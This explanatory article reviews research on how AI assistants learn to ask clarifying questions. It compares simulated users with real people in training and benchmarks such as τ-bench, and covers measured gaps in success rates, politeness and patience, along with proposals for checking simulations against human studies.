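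Both groups also found that asking too many questions did harm, even though simulated users don't get tired. IntentRL's reports were best after nine rounds of questions and slightly worse after twelve. Deng and colleagues' success rates peaked at a moderate number of questions, then levelled off or fell. Models seem to get distracted by long conversations instead of ignoring unhelpful answers, so an extra question can make the result worse as well as take up the user's time.

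### Why some answers reveal more than others

The most useful questions often help an assistant predict things it didn't ask about. Suppose three details of the trip to Lyon are open: train or plane, a seat with or without a table, and a tight or a relaxed connection. The assistant has a 50% chance of guessing each one correctly. If it asks whether the user wants a table, it will get that detail right but still have to guess the other two, for an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 correct. If it asks whether the user needs to work on the way, the answer might let it predict each detail with 80% accuracy, for an average of 2.4. The broader question is better if it raises each prediction's accuracy above about 67%.

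Even when preferences are connected, Li and colleagues point out that asking is pointless if everyone wants the same thing, because the model could have predicted the answer. An answer may also reveal less about a particular person than it seems to. When Andukuri and colleagues gave a model the wrong simulated user's answers, the ideal response still became more probable as training went on, though much less than with the right user's answers. Some of what the model learned was therefore true of people in general, or at least of several of the simulated users.

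In *Asking the right questions?*, Brockbank, Dee and colleagues (2026) tested whether some questions help people get to know a stranger better than others. They analysed 279 pairs who chatted by text for ten minutes. Participants rated themselves on 44 personality statements before the chat and predicted their partner's ratings afterwards. Some pairs talked freely. Others chose from "deep" questions, such as "What would your past self think of your current self?", or from small talk, such as describing their last trip to the zoo. People in earlier research had rated the deep questions as much more informative.

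| Conversation | Typical error, on a 100-point scale | Probability that predictions beat guessing a typical person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free chat | 31.8 | 98% |
| Small talk | 32.4 | 67% |
| Deep questions | 32.7 | 31% |

The deep questions gave no advantage, and the differences in error between the three groups were too small to be reliable. Individual questions also made little difference. Only free chat clearly improved on guessing, but its participants were recruited for a separate study, so the comparison is weaker than one based on random assignment.

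The partner's reply seems to have mattered more than the question. People made more accurate predictions about partners who wrote more words, and especially about those who sent more messages. They greatly underestimated how anxious and moody their partners were, perhaps because few people admit to this when they have just met someone. A question that should be revealing in theory can therefore get a guarded answer. Brockbank and colleagues suggest that people may need to build trust before they answer deep questions openly, which is hard to do in ten minutes.

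The study measured personality, which is broader than the preferences an assistant needs to know. Knowing that someone is conscientious doesn't help much in predicting which train they want, and participants may have learned things about their partners that a personality questionnaire doesn't cover. An assistant will probably learn more from a modest question that the user answers fully, such as whether they need to work on the train, than from a profound one they avoid. Free conversation also lets people follow up on what their partner just said, which is harder when they have to choose from a list.

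## Do results with simulated users hold for real people?

Assistants that learnt from simulated users have helped real people in some experiments and made no difference in others. Success rates measured with simulated users are usually higher than those with real people. The differences between simulated and real users matter most when an assistant is learning whether to ask, because a typical simulated user answers every question, knows the answer and never loses patience.

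### How a simulated user works

Training an assistant with real people would be slow and expensive. Pranav and colleagues trained their picture assistant for up to 300 rounds, each with 8 requests and 32 attempts at every request, for a total of up to 76,800 conversations. The people in their study took about seven minutes per session and earned $12 an hour. At that rate, the same training with people would take about 9,000 hours and cost over $100,000, and any change to the method would mean paying again. A simulated user can also bring the same problem to two assistants, and the researcher knows the correct intent because it is written down.

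To build one, a developer gives a language model a hidden goal, instructions for playing the part, and a rule about what it may reveal. In τ-bench, a widely used test in which an AI agent serves airline and retail customers, one hidden goal is to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no suitable keyboard is in stock, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent sees none of this until the simulated customer mentions it. (Digital twins, which an earlier section covers, imitate a particular person, but these simulated users need only be plausible.)

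The rules for what a simulated user may reveal vary widely. One set of instructions in *InfoPO* (2026) tells the simulated user to give complete answers and to offer extra information when the agent is progressing well. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the simulated user reveals a hidden detail only if a question matches it, and deflects other questions without giving hints. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) adapts the rule to the task, so a simulated user who has the answer to a maths problem may point out a wrong step but must not hint at the answer.

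Deng and colleagues adopted the strict simulated user described earlier after a more cooperative one had taught their assistant to ask almost only vague questions. But a simulated user can also be too strict. A real traveller who is asked "train or plane?" may reply "train, and I have to be there by ten", while a strict simulated one says only "train". An assistant trained with the strict one may learn to ask about every detail separately.

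Simulated users also break the rules they are given. According to *MultiVerse* (2026), the developers of a successor to τ-bench found errors in 40 to 47% of conversations with the original simulated user, and in 16% after they restricted what the simulated user could do. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports that the simulated user broke its instructions in nearly a quarter of the conversations in which the agent succeeded.

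### Customers who are too easy to serve

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people. In the study, 451 participants played the customer in the benchmark's 165 tasks, and then 31 language models played the same role in the same tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

They scored resemblance from 0 to 100 by averaging six measures. Four cover behaviour: style of writing, how much information the customer gives at once, how they deal with uncertainty, and how they react to errors. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds, and the sixth compares customers' ratings of the agent. Each behavioural measure combines several rates, and each rate is scored as

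$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

where $M$ is the model's rate and $H$ is people's. For example, 15.3% of people's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of about 48. Different groups of people scored 92.7 overall when compared with one another. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

| Share of customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
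|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change approach or suggest an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer gave a name and postcode with no other words, wasn't sure which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, confirmed the order and the form of refund in one message, and finished in three turns.

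The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, up to 77.8%. Simulated customers also rated the agent more generously afterwards. On average, GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance.

Real customers may succeed at a different rate from the people in this study. The participants were acting from a script, and someone who overlooks a line in it may fail a task that they would have completed if the air purifier were theirs. The automatic scoring is questionable too, since people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench counted as failures. The comparison between people and models is more reliable than either rate alone, because the tasks and scoring were the same for both.

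### Errors that an average hides

Two months earlier, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) had compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. It used 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The American participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age groups. GPT-4o was the agent and also played the simulated user.

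The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with Americans and 50.0% with simulated users. That looks close, but errors in opposite directions had partly cancelled out. The researchers therefore calculated a calibration error, which adds up the gaps at each level without letting them cancel:

$$\text{error} = \sum_i w_i\,\big|s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}}\big|$$

Here $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of people's tasks at that level. The error for Americans was 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39.0% with people.

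How the researchers sorted the tasks probably explains part of this. They ran each task five times with a simulated user and put it in the hardest level if every run failed, so people could not do worse on those tasks. A task that simulated users complete 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row. When Seshadri and colleagues ran the tasks again with an instruction to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level, which suggests that the levels were unstable.

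On the moderate tasks, people also made mistakes that simulated users rarely make. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated users, who followed their instructions more precisely. A developer who looked only at the simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's execution and too little on helping people who misread or forget something.

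The errors also differed between groups. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English, with a calibration error of 11.7 points, and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English, with a calibration error of 20.3 points. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap in success widened to 19 points, though that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

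Results depend even on which model simulates the user. The same agent's success rate on all 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in the agent.

### Coding and writing

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, May 2026) suggests that the problem isn't limited to customer service. The researchers had 24 simulated users pursue goals from real conversations about coding and writing. A language model described how each user made requests, gave background and responded to the assistant. The researchers then sorted the descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group.

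They measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_c P_c \log\frac{P_c}{M_c} + \tfrac12\sum_c Q_c \log\frac{Q_c}{M_c}$$

$P_c$ and $Q_c$ are the shares of real and simulated users in group $c$, and $M_c$ is their average. The result is 0 if the shares are identical. Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by only 0.028 in coding and 0.020 in writing. The simulated users closest to real ones were Gemini 3.1 Pro in coding, at 0.246, and UserLM-8b in writing, at 0.411. UserLM-8b was trained on real users' messages, some of them probably from the same collection.

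When Gemini simulated users in coding conversations, it was good at rejecting solutions and asking for alternatives. But it rarely reproduced real users' terse, businesslike messages, and it added greetings and thanks that they seldom wrote. Part of the gap may have come from a difference in assistants, because the real users had talked to older ChatGPT models and the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5.

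Many of the simulated users behaved much like one another, so testing an assistant with five of them may give five similar results that are all wrong in the same way.

### What an assistant learns about asking

In an example with invented figures, an assistant is again 70% sure when its user wants to travel, and the right booking is worth 10 points. The simulated user always answers correctly, and the developer subtracts nothing for the question. A real user answers 85% of the time and otherwise closes the window, leaving a result worth 0. Their answers are right 90% of the time, and being asked subtracts 1 point.

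| | Simulated user | Real user |
|---|---|---|
| Value of acting now | 7 | 7 |
| Value of asking first | 10 | 0.85 × 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 6.65 |

In this example, asking looks clearly better than guessing with the simulated user but is slightly worse with the real one. No single error would reverse the choice. If the two users differed only in time, only in wrong answers or only in departures, asking would still be worth at least 8.5 points. The three moderate errors together do reverse it, so checking each one separately could miss the problem.

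Other errors make asking look less useful than it is. A simulated customer who gives the name, order number and preferred refund in the first messages leaves little to ask about, so an agent can score well without learning to ask. Guessing also seems harmless when the simulated customer overlooks the agent's mistakes or corrects them politely and in full. Real people often write something like "wrong reservation" and leave the agent to work out the rest. Because some errors overstate the value of asking and others understate it, a developer can't correct them all by subtracting a fixed penalty for each question.

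Simulated users can also make a question look useful when many real people couldn't answer it. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) notes that simulated users often know more than the people they represent. For example, an assistant trained with them may learn to ask which fare conditions the user wants, although many travellers wouldn't know until someone explained the conditions.

Patience is hard to simulate as well. Pranav and colleagues' impatient user stopped according to a simple rule, in which the chance of answering no more than $b$ questions out of a possible $B$ is

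$$\Pr(p \le b) = \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}$$

The study with people had a limit of 15 questions. The rule would predict that about 9% of users stop after three questions or fewer, but people stopped that early in at least half the sessions. The rule also doesn't depend on what the assistant asks, whereas people stopped sooner with the better assistant. Pranav and colleagues suggest that a future simulated user's patience could depend on how much important information is still missing.

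### When training on simulated users helps

That study is still the clearest case of success, because an assistant trained entirely on simulated users got better pictures for 76 real people. The benefit was smaller than in simulation. Training increased the gain in similarity by 0.040 to 0.195 with simulated users and by 0.014 to 0.034 with people, depending on the measure and the conditions.

Other training of this kind has failed to help people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant in the same way except for the simulated user. One simulated user was a model instructed to act like a user, and the other was the same model after further training on real users' messages to ChatGPT. 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better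 response at each turn. Other language models also compared the assistants on 1,024 real requests.

| Comparison | Chosen by people | Won on real requests, judged by models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing user, against untrained | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Trained with the user based on real messages, against untrained | 58.1% | 68.4% |
| Trained with the user based on real messages, against the role-playing one | 57.3% | 63.9% |

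Training with the role-playing user made no detectable difference to people. Giving the simulated user varied personalities helped somewhat on the real requests. Using a larger model to play the user brought no significant gain unless that model was trained on real messages.

Pranav and colleagues' training worked even though their simulated user was also a model following instructions. This is probably because it only had to look up facts in a description of a picture, such as whether the sky was blue, whereas Suh and colleagues' simulated users had to react to drafts as a person would. This fits the finding that the two kinds of training differed most on creative writing and did not differ significantly on maths or coding, where success depends more on getting the right answer. Simulated users may therefore be good enough to teach an assistant which facts to ask for, but not how people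 respond to being asked.

### Making simulated users more realistic

Telling a model to behave more like a person is the easiest fix, but it is unreliable. Zhou, Sun and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, compared with 6% for people. Its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. When Seshadri and colleagues told a model to be less polite, the calibration error fell for Indian and Kenyan participants but rose for speakers of Standard American English.

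Mehri and colleagues tried picking one of two models at random for each conversation. Combining Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the gap in coding from 0.246 to 0.226, still eight times the gap between real users. Combining models that behaved alike didn't help.

Training on human conversations is more promising, but the conversations have to suit the task. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested four models trained to imitate people, and all scored below 68 for resemblance. Agents had low success rates with these simulated users, which the researchers attribute to the models' difficulty following complex customer instructions. At Meta, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this in *MIMESIS* by training a simulated user on conversations in which people also explained why they sent each message. They then taught it 13 realistic habits, including gradually changing the requirements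 and not cooperating with clarifying questions.

Agents trained with MIMESIS did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when both were tested on nine new simulated users. No people tested these agents, so the benefit to real users is still a prediction. Phan and colleagues also report that an agent succeeded on 82 to 84% of τ-bench tasks when general-purpose models played the user, compared with 63.6% when people did. The 63.6% matches what Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured with an older agent. If it comes from that study, some of the difference is due to the better agent.

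A simulated user can also score high for realism despite serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal, approving broken work or favouring one agent. They counted a fault as detected if any score in a set of measures reliably fell. Three earlier sets of measures each detected five or six faults, and the behavioural index from the Sim2Real study detected none. Some scores even rose when the simulated user approved broken work.

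Their own measures detected all ten faults, though they had designed the faults too. The measures check whether a simulated user ranks agents as real users do, whether simulated users as a group behave like real ones, and whether each one keeps to the goal and requirements of the person it represents. None of the six simulated users they tested was best on all three. Stopping conversations too early improved the group scores, because the simulated users normally talked for longer than people.

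### Checks with real people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents widely in simulation, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. Developers should improve the simulated user with conversations from one group of people and test it with conversations from another.

To test a policy for asking, a developer would also need to randomly assign real users to an assistant that asks or one that acts on its best guess. For each question, the developer should record whether the user answered, how long they took, whether they left, and whether the answer matched the final result they accepted. These records would replace the invented figures of 85%, 90% and 1 point in the example above. The developer should also count corrections and check for mistakes the user missed, because otherwise guessing will look better than it is.

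Such a test needs only about 160 independent conversations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 63.6% and 77.8% success. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 65% takes about 1,500 per group. Testing each dialect or age group separately multiplies these numbers, but an average across all users could hide a policy that works for some of them and fails for others.

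Where possible, the participants should have something of their own at stake, such as a trip they intend to take. People following a script already know exactly what they're supposed to want, so they can't show how a question affects someone who hasn't decided. Developers also need to repeat the check as training continues. Suh and colleagues point out that a simulated user must stay realistic as the assistant changes. One that answered the old assistant's questions plausibly may answer the new one's quite differently from how people would.
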